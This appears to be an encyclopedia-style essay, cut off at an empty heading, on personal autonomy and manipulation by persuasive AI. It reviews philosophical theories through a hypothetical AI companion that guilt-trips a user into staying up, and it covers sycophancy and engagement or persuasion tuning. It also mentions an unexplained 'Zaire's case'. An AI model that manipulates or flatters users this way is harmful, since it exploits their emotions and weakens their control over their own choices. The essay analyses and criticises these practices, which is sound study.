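# Personal autonomy and AI persuasion: the dispute over the threat, and the defences in education, regulation and user control

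## What personal autonomy is, and how it differs from free will

Personal autonomy is governing one's life by one's own motives and values. People appeal to it to explain why a patient's consent matters, why lying to someone is wrong, and why a state should hesitate before overruling adults for their own good. Critics of conversational AI now appeal to it too, arguing that companies can tune AI systems to hold attention or change minds, and that this weakens people's ability to make and refuse choices for themselves. Other writers think the critics overrate the danger. Those who share the worry disagree about whether to favour education, regulation of design, or tools that give users more control. Everyone in these disputes relies on some idea of what autonomy is, and philosophers have proposed several.

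An example helps to compare them. Carol has spent an hour talking to an AI companion, a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner. It is past midnight and she has an early shift, so she types that she is going to bed. The companion replies that it will be lonely without her. Carol feels a pang, answers kindly, and is still talking to it forty minutes later. Nobody forced her to stay, but it is harder to say whether the companion's message interfered with her autonomy.

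### Kinds of influence

Rational persuasion is influence by honest reasons and evidence that the other person can assess. If the companion had persuaded Carol by truthfully pointing out that tomorrow was a public holiday and she could sleep late, that would have been rational persuasion. Coercion uses force or threats to make the alternatives so bad that one could not reasonably expect anyone to choose them. An app that threatened to publish Carol's messages unless she stayed would be coercing her.

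A nudge is a change in how options are presented that steers a choice without removing any option. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the term, had in mind influences that help people choose better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the examples of a cafeteria manager who puts the healthier food at eye level and a surgeon who mentions a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate. An app could nudge Carol to go to bed by dimming the screen at midnight, or to keep using it by making the exit button small.

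Manipulation is a form of influence distinct from coercion and rational persuasion, and it is commonly thought to misuse the way a person decides. The philosopher Joseph Raz said that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". Familiar examples include the guilt trip and emotional blackmail, in which someone threatens to sulk or withdraw friendship. The companion's reply looks much like a guilt trip. Philosophers still dispute the exact definition and which nudges count. Some stress hidden influence, while others stress trickery or pressure.

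Two kinds of AI system matter most here. A recommender system ranks videos, posts or products for each user by predicting what that user will watch, click or buy. A chatbot writes replies, and most chatbots now run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to generate them. Developers tune either kind by choosing a score and adjusting the system until its outputs score higher. In engagement tuning, the score is how long people stay, how often they return or how highly they rate the system. In persuasion tuning, it is how far people's beliefs or behaviour shift. Developers can also pursue persuasion without further training, by giving the model written instructions.

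Carol can receive the lonely reply even if nobody wrote it. If earlier users stayed longer after similar messages, tuning for time spent will make them more common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm of this kind, which tries out content and notifications and keeps whatever raises engagement. It could end up using influences that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers call influence manipulative only if somebody intends it. Michael Klenk would use the word for any influence that operates without regard for whether it shows people real reasons, and that standard fits a tuned system fairly well.

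### Accounts of personal autonomy

Every choice has causes outside the chooser, so a theory of autonomy has to explain which causes are a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes the task as separating influences that undermine self-government from those that merely play a part in it. Philosophers agree that the clearest threats are brainwashing and addiction, but they disagree about what makes them threats, so they have no shared rule for milder cases like Carol's.

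Harry Frankfurt's answer, from the early 1970s, depends on how a person's desires fit together. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order desire is a desire about one's desires, and Frankfurt calls it a second-order volition when a person wants a particular first-order desire to move her to act. She is autonomous when she acts on a desire that she wants to act on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on normative questions about autonomy gives the example of a smoker who enjoys lighting up but wishes he did not want to. He does not endorse the desire, and to the extent that he cannot change the habit, he is not autonomous with respect to smoking. If Carol stays while wishing that her pang of guilt did not influence her, she is in the smoker's position. If she is glad to be the sort of person who keeps a lonely companion company, then on Frankfurt's view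 she stays autonomously, regardless of where the gladness came from.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that this leads to a regress. Carol's second-order volition is supposed to settle where she stands, but it is itself a desire, and one can ask whether she stands behind it. If settling that takes a third-order desire, then settling whether she stands behind the third takes a fourth, and so on. If it takes nothing further, it is unclear why the second-order desire has an authority that the first lacked. Frankfurt replied that the series ends when a person commits decisively, without reservation and with no sense that there is reason to keep deliberating. He argued that stopping there is not arbitrary, because such a commitment heals an inner division and guides later choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* records that he has since appealed to a weaker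 condition, that the person is satisfied with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness or resistance. Watson himself preferred to ask what a person judges most worth doing, which for Carol at midnight is sleeping.

A second objection concerns where desires and volitions come from. A hypnotist could implant both a desire and a second-order volition that fits it perfectly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* calls this the problem of manipulation. It bears on AI companions more directly than the regress does, because months of nightly conversation could plausibly shape what Carol wants to want. She might come to think of herself as someone who never leaves first. Frankfurt's appeal to satisfaction doesn't answer this objection, because a person completely won over by an influence feels no restlessness about it.

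*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) divides defenders of the hierarchy into two groups. Frankfurt and others focus on the structure of the will, while a second group, which includes Gerald Dworkin, focuses on the procedure by which people arrive at their attitudes. Lee (2023) explains in *Relational approaches to personal autonomy* that Dworkin found Frankfurt's test too local because it picks out particular preferences over short periods. Dworkin considers a longer stretch of life and asks whether a person has the capacity to reflect critically on her desires, to accept or change them in light of her higher values, and to act on the result.

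On that view, we learn little about Carol's autonomy from one late night. It depends on whether, over the weeks, she can ask herself if she wants the companion's professed loneliness to move her, and can change her habits if she doesn't. In his early work Dworkin also required procedural independence, meaning that other people must not have shaped the reflection itself through undue influence. The usual examples are indoctrination, misinformation, blackmail and compulsion. This requirement covers the case of the hypnotist, but it needs a criterion for "undue", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an account is incomplete if it merely stipulates that some influences interfere with a person's thinking. People disagree about whether a chatbot's sad goodbye belongs on the list.

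John Christman tries to find the criterion in the history of the desire. In his 1991 version, a person acts autonomously on a desire only if she would not reject it after minimally rational reflection on how she acquired it. In later work, he asks whether she would feel alienated from it after sustained reflection in a variety of settings, meaning that she would want to repudiate it or would feel constrained by it. To apply the test to Carol, one would tell her that the companion produces lonely goodbyes because earlier users stayed longer after them. Her wish to stay fails the test if she then feels manipulated, and passes if she doesn't mind.

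The test is hypothetical, so Carol can be autonomous without ever carrying it out. But working out the result requires knowing how the developer tuned the system, which users seldom know. The theory has other difficulties. A person may endorse a desire but resent how she acquired it, like a pianist who loves playing but whose parents bullied her into practising. And Sarah Buss argues that autonomous people would not feel alienated from every deceptive or manipulative influence, because some of these influences, such as those in courtship, are benign or even valuable to them. If she is right, we cannot conclude that Carol lost any autonomy just because a reply was manipulative.

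Raz's account, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), is about what it takes to be part author of one's life, more than about single desires. He set three conditions: the mental abilities to form plans and carry them out, an adequate range of options, and independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation by others. Having many options is not enough to make the range adequate. Raz imagines a man stuck in a pit with enough food to live on. The man is not leading an autonomous life, because he can decide when to eat and sleep but very little else.

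Carol meets the first condition, though perhaps less fully at one in the morning than at noon. Whether she meets the second depends on whether she has other company, such as friends she can ring tomorrow. Without it, leaving the companion would mean giving up the only company she has. Under the third condition, the reply itself counts against her autonomy if it really is manipulation, even if she has a clear head and plenty of friends.

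Relational accounts extend the point about friends, holding that people develop and keep the ability to govern themselves only within relationships and social conditions that support it. Feminist philosophers developed these accounts in opposition to an ideal of self-sufficiency that they considered false and rather male. Marilyn Friedman's example, which Lee retells, is the painter Paul Gauguin, who left his family to pursue his art. His admirers generally saw this as an expression of his autonomy and paid little attention to the support his family had given him. Relationships can also damage autonomy. Some relational theorists stress self-respect and self-trust, and argue that if others have taught a person to distrust her own judgement, she cannot form a point of view that is truly hers.

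Applying these accounts to Carol means examining her circumstances rather than the message. If she grew up learning that a good person never leaves anybody lonely, the reply will influence her more than it would someone who learned otherwise. By the same reasoning, a companion might strengthen a person's autonomy if talking to it restored confidence that other people had taken away.

Philosophers disagree about how much autonomy depends on a person's surroundings. Marina Oshana treats favourable external conditions as necessary for autonomy. Christman thinks a person can be autonomous in a setting that gives her little room to act on her values. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a compromise in which autonomy comes in degrees and is more robust in favourable surroundings. This graded view suits the argument about AI, because the plausible complaint against a chatbot is that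 it leaves someone somewhat less in charge of her life.

### Free will and global manipulation

Autonomy and free will overlap in ordinary speech and partly in the literature. Frankfurt put forward his hierarchy in 1971 as an account of free will, which teaching notes from Pomona College paraphrase as being free to will what one wants to will. Pereboom, in *Free Will*, distinguishes four other senses of the term: being able to refrain from what one does, acting without causes beyond one's control determining the act, being responsive to reasons, and having the control that moral responsibility requires. The last dominates the current debate and contrasts most clearly with autonomy. Carol's autonomy depends on whether she was running her evening by her own values, while her free will in this sense depends on whether she had enough control to answer for what she did. If she oversleeps and a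 colleague has to cover her shift, the colleague may reasonably be annoyed with her, and she may be annoyed with herself.

Philosophers disagree about how closely autonomy and moral responsibility go together. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza have defended the view that autonomous actions and the actions people are responsible for are the same or nearly so. Michael McKenna, in *The Relationship between Autonomous and Morally Responsible Agency* (2009), argues that on one reasonable account of autonomy, neither autonomy nor responsibility is necessary for the other. Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "autonomy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ties accountability to the minimal conditions of self-government, which distinguish a person's self-governed acts from her other intentional acts. The autonomy that people fear losing to AI is richer than that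 minimum and comes in degrees, so someone can have less of it and still be well above the threshold for responsibility.

The literature on free will discusses manipulation at length, but mostly global manipulation, in which someone programs or reprograms all or most of a person's mental states, for example by brain engineering, supernatural means or total indoctrination. This is very different from a guilt trip. Pereboom's four-case argument is among the best-known uses of the idea, and *In defence of the Four-Case Argument* (Matheson, 2015) sets it out in full. In each case, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons.

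- In Case 1, neuroscientists use a radio-like device to produce Plum's mental states from moment to moment, and push buttons that make him reason egoistically.
- In Case 2, the neuroscientists cannot control Plum directly, but they created him and programmed him to weigh reasons in the same egoistic way.
- In Case 3, strict training at home and in his community gave Plum this character when he was too young to prevent it.
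- In Case 4, Plum had a normal upbringing in a world where earlier physical causes determine everything that happens.

Pereboom argues against compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if earlier causes determine all their actions. In each of his cases, Plum meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set. The desire he acts on conforms to his second-order desires, he would have chosen differently in some situations where the reasons were different, and he has no irresistible urge to kill. Yet Plum does not seem responsible in Case 1. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between any case and the next, so he concludes that Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either.

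One might answer that Case 4 differs because no other agent controls Plum there. Pereboom replies that Plum would be equally excused if a machine that formed by accident had induced the same states in him. He argues that the best explanation of all the verdicts is that causes beyond Plum's control determined what he did.

Compatibilists have replied in two main ways. Some look for a difference between the cases that Pereboom missed. Demetriou, for instance, argues that in Case 1 the neuroscientists do so much that Plum is not really an agent. McKenna accepts that the cases are alike but reasons in the opposite direction. He argues that because it is far from clear that the ordinary man in Case 4 lacks responsibility, it is not clear that Plum lacks it in Case 1 either. Matheson defends the original argument against Demetriou and thinks that compatibilists still need to answer it.

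Carol's evening differs from all of Plum's cases in the respects that matter. The companion worked on one feeling, on one night, by sending her a sentence she could read. Her other values, her memory and her ability to reason were intact, and she could have used them to object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) observes that people do not normally think everyday manipulation removes free will. They think they could have resisted the sales pitch or the pushy friend, and they may blame themselves afterwards for giving in.

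Theories of free will therefore give little support to the idea that persuasive chatbots in particular threaten it. If Pereboom is right, people in a fully determined world lack the free will needed to deserve blame, with or without chatbots. If compatibilists are right, Carol keeps her free will as long as she can weigh reasons and act on them. Libertarians, who believe that earlier causes do not determine free choices, have no particular reason to think that one message determined Carol's choice.

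The harder cases lie between Carol and Plum. In stories modelled on *Brave New World*, a society conditions children from birth to accept their assigned roles. Watson describes the victims as unable to see the significance of certain alternatives or to reflect on where their motives came from. Such people plausibly lack a freedom that matters for responsibility. An AI system that shaped a child's thinking over many years would come closer to this than anything in Carol's evening. Philosophers have done little work on whether everyday manipulation removes a small share of the freedom that global manipulation removes completely.

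### What it takes to refuse

The capacity to refuse is the ability to decline, stop or leave when one judges there is reason to. None of these philosophers defines autonomy as this capacity, but their accounts imply a good deal about what the capacity involves.

Dworkin and Christman both rely on critical reflection, and people can reflect on an influence only if they notice it. A person may notice only part of it. Carol sees the message and may recognise it as a plea, but has no idea that a tuning process favoured such pleas because they make people stay longer. People can also notice everything and still give in, which is how guilt trips and nagging usually work.

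Carol also needs reasons of her own to set against it. One is her early shift, and another is probably her view of how large a place the companion should have in her life. Frankfurt would look for these reasons among the desires she endorses, while Watson would look among her judgements of what is worth doing. Relational theorists would add that she has to trust these reasons, because a person who doubts her own judgement may have an excellent reason to log off and still defer to whoever sounds hurt.

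Finally, she has to be able to act on those reasons without too much difficulty or distress, which depends partly on her and partly on her situation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts self-control, resolve and calmness among the competencies that autonomy requires, and Michael Cholbi has suggested that manipulators can wear down a person's resistance to temptation until her intentions no longer reflect her considered values. Her situation includes the consequences of leaving and any obstacles that a designer has put in her way. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug mainly because the doctor would be upset by a refusal. The patient could refuse without overwhelming difficulty, but it would be awkward, and they classify the doctor's influence as manipulation. Carol can close the app with one tap, but she would feel that she had abandoned someone,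 and how hard that feeling is to bear varies with how lonely she is.

Carol does not have to use this capacity. If she understands why the message came, thinks it over and decides she would like another half hour of company, she has governed herself just as well as if she had gone to bed.

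## The case that persuasive AI undermines autonomy

Critics of persuasive AI start by observing that users like Carol seldom know why a system sends them a particular message. They argue that systems tuned for attention or persuasion manipulate people, and that manipulation undermines autonomy. The first premise is harder to defend than it looks, because philosophers disagree about what manipulation is and a tuned system may not intend anything. The second premise must hold even when the manipulated person ends up better off.

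### Hidden influence

The best-known version of the argument is older than today's chatbots. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, wrote mainly about targeted advertising and voter profiling. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily detect it by trying to work out what was affecting her choice. Persuasion and coercion usually happen in the open. The victim of a mugging, for example, knows what the mugger is doing. Someone who discovers that she has been manipulated feels played, because she finds that she did not understand why she acted.

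The weaknesses include biases that nearly everyone shares, such as following the crowd, and personal ones, such as a particular fear or a shortage of money. A manipulator can exploit them by planting a false belief, but can also tempt or frighten people, or frame their options cleverly, without saying anything untrue. A nutrition label is not manipulative on this definition, because it is open and helps people reflect. Putting healthy food at eye level plausibly is manipulative, although Susser and colleagues allow that the benefit might justify it.

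They give three reasons why digital systems suit this kind of influence. First, companies collect data that show when and how each person is easiest to sway. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on an internal Facebook document about the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt stressed, anxious or like failures. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements at them, but did not deny that it could. Second, digital platforms can act on such data immediately and automatically. Susser (2019), in *Invisible Influence*, asks what would happen if the cafeteria in the familiar example rearranged itself for every person who walked in. Websites and apps routinely do this, though it would be hard with real shelves. Third, people stop noticing tools they use every day. Just as a carpenter pays attention to the nail rather than the hammer, someone scrolling through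 a feed pays attention to the posts rather than how the app has arranged them.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes a case that closely resembles Carol's. When a driver tried to log off from Uber, the ride-hailing app might tell him that he was "$10 away from making $330". The figure was arbitrary, but people dislike stopping just short of a goal.

Chatbots add to these advantages. Cheong (2024), in *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy*, points out that social media companies gather most of their data as a by-product of people talking to one another, whereas users tell a chatbot about their worries and plans directly. They often do so while still making up their minds, so a suggestion can shape a thought as it forms. Cheong also stresses that the influence can build up over many conversations, which makes each step harder to notice.

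Susser and colleagues argue that hidden influence undermines autonomy in two ways. It can lead people towards ends they have not chosen, as when a countdown clock hurries a shopper into a purchase that doesn't fit her considered values. It can also make people act for reasons that are not their own, even when they have chosen the end. Both claims fit theories of autonomy that rely on critical reflection, such as Dworkin's and Christman's.

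Writers on AI still rely on this idea. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in LLMs, treats influence as most dangerous when people don't fully realise how or why it is shaping their judgement.

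### Guilt trips and nagging

The lonely goodbye is an awkward case for this definition because Carol can see it. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, collects examples of manipulation that nobody hides. In one, which he takes from Anne Barnhill, a father does not want his daughter to visit New York. All weekend he repeats that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. In another, a marketing expert approaching her thirtieth birthday sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why they are appearing and tries to ignore them, yet she starts to doubt her plan not to have children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the example of a teenager who nags for a new phone without hiding the method or the aim.

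Susser and colleagues reply that open guilt-trippers are usually trying to hide their strategy and failing. They argue that once the target knows about the influence, she can take it into account like any other fact about her situation, so the manipulation has not succeeded. This may be true of some clumsy manipulators, but it does not fit the teenager, who never tried to hide anything. Zaire's case also suggests that people cannot always discount an influence they know about.

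Klenk further objects that if manipulation must be hidden, whether it has happened depends on how alert the victim was. A car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride has done the same thing whether or not the buyer sees through it. The definition also implies that people could often prevent manipulation by paying more attention, which makes the victims look partly at fault. Klenk worries that governments would then find it easier to educate the public than to restrain the manipulators.

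A defender of the hidden-influence view could say that the tuning behind the message is hidden from Carol, so the companion still fits the definition. But suppose the app displayed a notice saying that it sends sad goodbyes because they keep people talking, and Carol read the notice, felt the same pang and stayed just as long. On this view, the message would no longer count as manipulation, even though it worked on her in the same way. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes the more modest view that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation, but one that fails in cases such as guilt trips.

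### Other definitions

Other philosophers hold that manipulation is essentially trickery. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something barely relevant to the choice. Barnhill's version adds that falling short is typically not in the person's interest. On this view, a chatbot would be manipulating if it invented a statistic to win an argument, or praised a weak business plan until the user believed in it. Such praise is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. If the companion cannot feel lonely, its goodbye is also manipulative, because Carol's guilt is misplaced. But an app that sends five truthful reminders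 in one evening need not trick anybody.

Those reminders do count if manipulation is a kind of pressure. Faden, Beauchamp and King place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion, harder to resist than an argument but easier to resist than a threat. Their account would also cover a cancellation page that asks four times whether the customer is sure, and the lonely goodbye, which makes leaving feel like abandoning someone. The invented statistic exerts no pressure, so it would have to count for some other reason. Most philosophers who write about pressure accept this, and claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure would not explain why two such different things should share a name.

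Noggle's more recent answer, from 2025, is that trickery and pressure both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty belief, emotion or other mental state. Pressure produces a choice that the person herself thinks is worse, which philosophers call an akratic choice. If Carol opens the app after the fifth reminder while thinking she ought to be asleep, the reminders have manipulated her. On this account, manipulation directly attacks the capacity to refuse, because the person knows she has a reason to decline and gives in anyway. But pressure may not always work like this. The patient might reasonably decide that the doctor's goodwill is worth a pill, and then there is pressure but no obvious mistake.

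Massimo Renzo, also writing in 2025, defines manipulation as intentional interference with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, meant to make her either fail to do what she has reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. He insists that the victim keeps her ability to reason and that the manipulator uses it. This description suits conversation particularly well. Carol might think that the companion is lonely, that one shouldn't leave a lonely friend, and that she should therefore stay. She is reasoning competently from a premise the app supplied. Renzo's account would also cover a health chatbot whose operator has it exaggerate a risk so that users take exercise they need anyway. It is unsettled whether the reasons that matter are the ones a person thinks she has or the ones she really has.

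Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows that person reasons to do so. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) compares the manipulator to Harry Frankfurt's bullshitter, who does not care whether what he says is true, whereas a liar wants to say something false. Likewise, a manipulator need not want to mislead anyone.

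This definition is the broadest of them when applied to AI. It covers the lonely goodbye, the invented statistic and the fifth reminder, if the developer chose or kept them only for their effect. It also covers some honest arguments. A chatbot tuned to persuade people to get vaccinated might give a hesitant user accurate and relevant evidence because such evidence scored well. The influence would be careless even though the user received good reasons, because the tuning would have favoured a falsehood that scored better. Critics of persuasion tuning may welcome this result, because it means that the fault lies in the method and the good outcome is luck. But the user is now better placed to decide for herself, and it would be odd to say that the evidence reduced her autonomy. Klenk does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition and thinks that parents often manipulate young children permissibly,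 so anyone who adopts his definition needs a separate argument that a particular case of manipulation does harm.

This disagreement weakens the critics' case less than one might expect. The companion's lonely goodbye counts as manipulation if that means trickery, pressure, an induced mistake or carelessness, and arguably if it means hidden influence. Barnhill suggests that people working in practical ethics should spend less time defining manipulation and instead ask which feature of an influence prompted the complaint, and whether that feature is a problem. In the companion's case, those features are a false impression of need and an attempt to make leaving harder. The bigger obstacle for the critics is that Renzo, like Susser and colleagues, holds that manipulation requires a manipulator who intends something.

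### Manipulation without intention

Perhaps no person wrote the goodbye message that the companion sent Carol. If tuning favoured it simply because people stayed, then nobody involved was trying to deceive or pressure anyone, and employees may never have read the message.

Some writers conclude that manipulation doesn't require intention. They can point out that even manipulation between people takes less intention than one might think. Marcia Baron argues that to manipulate someone, it is enough to want her to do something and to be reckless about how one gets her to do it. Kate Manne describes a woman named Joan who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and the gift-giving looks manipulative, although Joan doesn't consciously intend to make anyone feel guilty. Cheong goes further and defines AI manipulation without mentioning intention,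 as interaction with a system that changes a user's beliefs or behaviour by subtle means and without her full awareness. Cheong's reason is practical, since so many people contribute to a model's data, training and deployment that none of them may have intended the result.

If a definition of manipulation simply drops intention, it also covers some accidents. In a chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), edited by Jongepier and Klenk, Jessica Pepp and colleagues imagine a woman who is superstitious about cracks in the pavement and mistakes a streak of mud for one. The mud gives her a false belief, an unwarranted fear and a reason to change her step, but it has not manipulated her. To exclude such accidents, they propose that something manipulates people by a certain feature only if the feature's tendency to influence them in that way helps to explain why the feature is there.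 The mud fails this condition because it would be on the pavement whether or not it frightened anyone. The companion's sad goodbye meets it, since the companion produces such messages because similar ones kept earlier users talking.

Under this condition, a chatbot that misleads someone through an isolated error has not manipulated her. But if the developer tunes the chatbot on user ratings, and flattering errors survive because people rate them highly, then the errors' influence on users explains why they persist. Outsiders could test for this without knowing what anyone intended, by asking whether the tuning would have removed the message if it had stopped influencing users.

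One can instead insist that manipulation must be intentional and conclude that the algorithm manipulates nobody. This fits the ordinary view that manipulation is something one person does to another. But on this view, if two users received the same sad message, with the same result, only the one whose message came from a human marketer could complain of manipulation. A company could also avoid the accusation by letting software choose the messages and never reading them.

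If machines can have intentions of some sort, a definition of manipulation that requires intention can still cover some AI systems. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats intent as one of four aspects of AI manipulation, along with incentives, covertness and harm. A functional definition quoted in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* counts a system as intending a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. A simple algorithm that keeps whatever raises engagement would probably not qualify, but an LLM told to retain subscribers probably would if it worked out that a particular user responds to guilt and then wrote an appeal to match. On this approach, the more a system plans, the less it matters whether manipulation requires intention.

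A compromise is to say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. Sven Nyholm speaks of "manipulation-like" influence, and Pepp and colleagues compare such talk to saying that a crime scene suggests something about the crime, which is useful even though nobody means it literally. Speaking this way lets people criticise and regulate a system without first settling whether it has a mind. But if the influence only resembles manipulation, somebody still has to show that it is wrong for the same reasons. Pepp and colleagues lean towards revising the concept of manipulation so that it doesn't require intention. They think one purpose of the concept is to pick out things that influence people badly and systematically, and that the revised version serves this purpose better.

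The remaining answer uses Klenk's idea of carelessness. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) explains that one can apply his criterion to a machine by asking what function a means of influence serves. The goodbye is manipulative if its function is to keep people in the app and not even partly to reveal reasons to stay. Alternatively, the carelessness may belong to the designers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the possibility that an algorithm is manipulative when its designer took too little care to ensure that it would not interact manipulatively. This has the advantage of identifying someone who can answer for the result. It also makes the charge a matter of degree, because a developer who tested for guilt trips and missed a few was less careless than one who never tested for them.

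The choice between these answers matters more for assigning blame than for deciding whether Carol lost autonomy. Blame requires a person who did something wrong, and the most promising candidate is the designer, for carelessness. Whether Carol lost autonomy can be judged from what happened to her. Klenk makes a related point about Shakespeare's *Othello*, in which Iago tricks Othello into believing that his wife is unfaithful. If Iago turned out to be an android, Othello's belief would be just as much a product of manipulation. Christman's test gives the same result, since it does not depend on whether anyone meant to produce the desire. Raz's account is harder to apply, because his independence condition concerns manipulation by other people.

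### When the person benefits

Now suppose the companion uses its influence to send Carol to bed. At midnight it says it will worry about her all day if she is tired at work. She feels the same pang, logs off and sleeps well. If manipulation is wrong only because of its bad results, nobody has wronged her.

Susser and colleagues think that even well-meant manipulation does harm, because it damages the process of deciding rather than its outcome. They imagine someone who has fought a bad habit all his life and finds one day that it has vanished. He would be glad, but also confused and suspicious about where the change came from, and he would no longer understand why he acts as he does. They also quote T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture and write his own lectures, even though an expert might do both better, so that they reflect his taste and judgement.

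This explanation does not easily account for manipulation that supports a choice the person has already made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, until a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend seems to have protected her autonomy, yet it would still have been better to find another way. A defender of the explanation can answer that the manipulation was regrettable but justified, because it reduced her autonomy briefly and protected it in the longer term. The companion's bedtime message would be a milder case if Carol already wanted to stop at midnight. Sarah Buss rejects the explanation entirely, arguing that manipulated people still make their own choices.

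The main alternative draws on Immanuel Kant's principle that one must never treat a person merely as a means. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason can serve as well as a good one. On this view, manipulation is wrong because it treats someone as a mechanism to operate when one could have reasoned with her. Renzo argues more precisely that the manipulator uses the victim's own reasoning as the instrument. This is true even when the purpose is kind, because the manipulator is still imposing an end on her instead of leaving her to choose. Sophie Gibert, by contrast, thinks that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right.

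Kantians have to be careful not to condemn every appeal to feeling. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet works partly through disgust, but few people would say it treats smokers as machines. Renzo avoids this difficulty because he objects to turning someone's reasoning against itself, and an emotion that fits the facts need not do that.

Fleur Jongepier and Jan Willem Wieland apply the principle to political microtargeting, in which a party tailors its advertisements to each voter's interests or personality. They adopt Pauline Kleingeld's proposal that we use a person merely as a means if we don't make using them conditional on their genuine consent. They imagine a firm that profiles voters to help elect a fascist. One voter, Frank, supports the cause and sincerely agrees to the profiling, but the firm would have profiled him even if he had refused. Jongepier and Wieland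 conclude that the firm has used even Frank merely as a means.

By this standard, a company that runs an AI companion cannot excuse itself by showing that Carol accepted the terms of service, or even that she likes the messages. It would have to be willing to stop sending the messages to users who objected. A company that tunes its companion only for time spent gives no weight to what its users would agree to. The argument does not require showing that Carol lost any autonomy, so it is harder to rebut with evidence that she chose freely. But it concerns how the company treats her, and does not establish whether her ability to run her own life has been harmed.

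### Scale, and a right against manipulation

Critics argue that AI makes manipulation more of a threat because one operator can now shape the choices of millions. Most people learn to live with guilt trips from a relative, who can work on only a few people, all of whom know the relative and can complain or stay away. Sunstein opens *Manipulation* with a much larger case, a 2012 experiment in which Facebook's researchers altered the feeds of 689,003 strangers for one week. They showed some users fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones, to see whether this changed the emotions the users displayed.

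The simplest version of the argument is that small effects add up. If an AI's sad goodbye kept one user in a hundred talking for ten more minutes, an app with ten million users a night would gain a million minutes, or nearly 17,000 hours. The size of the effects in real systems is a question for experiments. Whatever their size, the total is a poor measure of lost autonomy, because each of the affected users in this example has lost only ten minutes.

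Scale matters more directly when one party pushes many people in the same direction. If a million voters are each swayed by different friends and relatives, the influences will partly cancel out, but a single operator's influence need not. Susser and colleagues argue that democratic institutions are valuable because they register decisions people have made for themselves, and that manipulating voters on a large scale therefore damages collective self-government as well as the individuals. Adam Pham, Alan Rubel and Clinton Castro argue that the wrong lies in the election itself, which can lose legitimacy through what they call emergent manipulation.

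Another concern is how much of a person's life the influence reaches. Susser and colleagues worry about online manipulation because it is so ordinary. Most theories of autonomy would agree that one evening of manipulation leaves Carol's autonomy largely intact. But if her AI companion, news feed, shopping apps and employer's software all steer her in ways she can't see, fewer of her choices will express her own values. Jeremy Waldron, whom they quote, asks what would happen to people's self-respect if so many of their choices resulted from manipulation, even for their own good.

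From arguments like these, Sunstein (2025) concludes in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* that people have a moral right not to be manipulated. Sunstein (2022), in *Manipulation As Theft*, gives two independent grounds for this right. The Kantian ground is that manipulation deprives people of agency, insults their dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The welfarist ground is that it replaces the choices of the person affected, who probably knows most about their own life, with those of an outsider who lacks important information.

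The second ground needs some adjustment for AI. An AI companion that has talked to Carol every night for a year may hold a lot of information about her, perhaps more than her friends do. The welfarist can reply that this information does her little good if the developer has tuned the system to prolong the conversation rather than serve her interests. The Kantian ground needs no adjustment, because a manipulator who knows someone well can insult her dignity as much as one who doesn't.

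Sunstein also argues that some manipulators are thieves, because they take by trickery what they could not rightly take by force. He thinks a legal right not to be manipulated would raise harder problems, since a vague definition could forbid too much, and he would start by prohibiting the most egregious practices. A moral right can tolerate more vagueness. If people have that right, Carol has a complaint against the company for the forty minutes it got from her with a false plea of loneliness, even if she enjoyed them.

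## The case that the danger is overstated

A sceptic can accept that the companion's lonely goodbye manipulated Carol and still deny that it threatened her autonomy. Several philosophers think that manipulation damages autonomy less than the critics suppose, or that much of it is harmless. Other sceptics doubt that persuasive technology has much power over people, and point out that an earlier generation made similar complaints about advertising. A more hopeful argument is that a machine able to change minds can free people from false beliefs.

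### Choosing under manipulation

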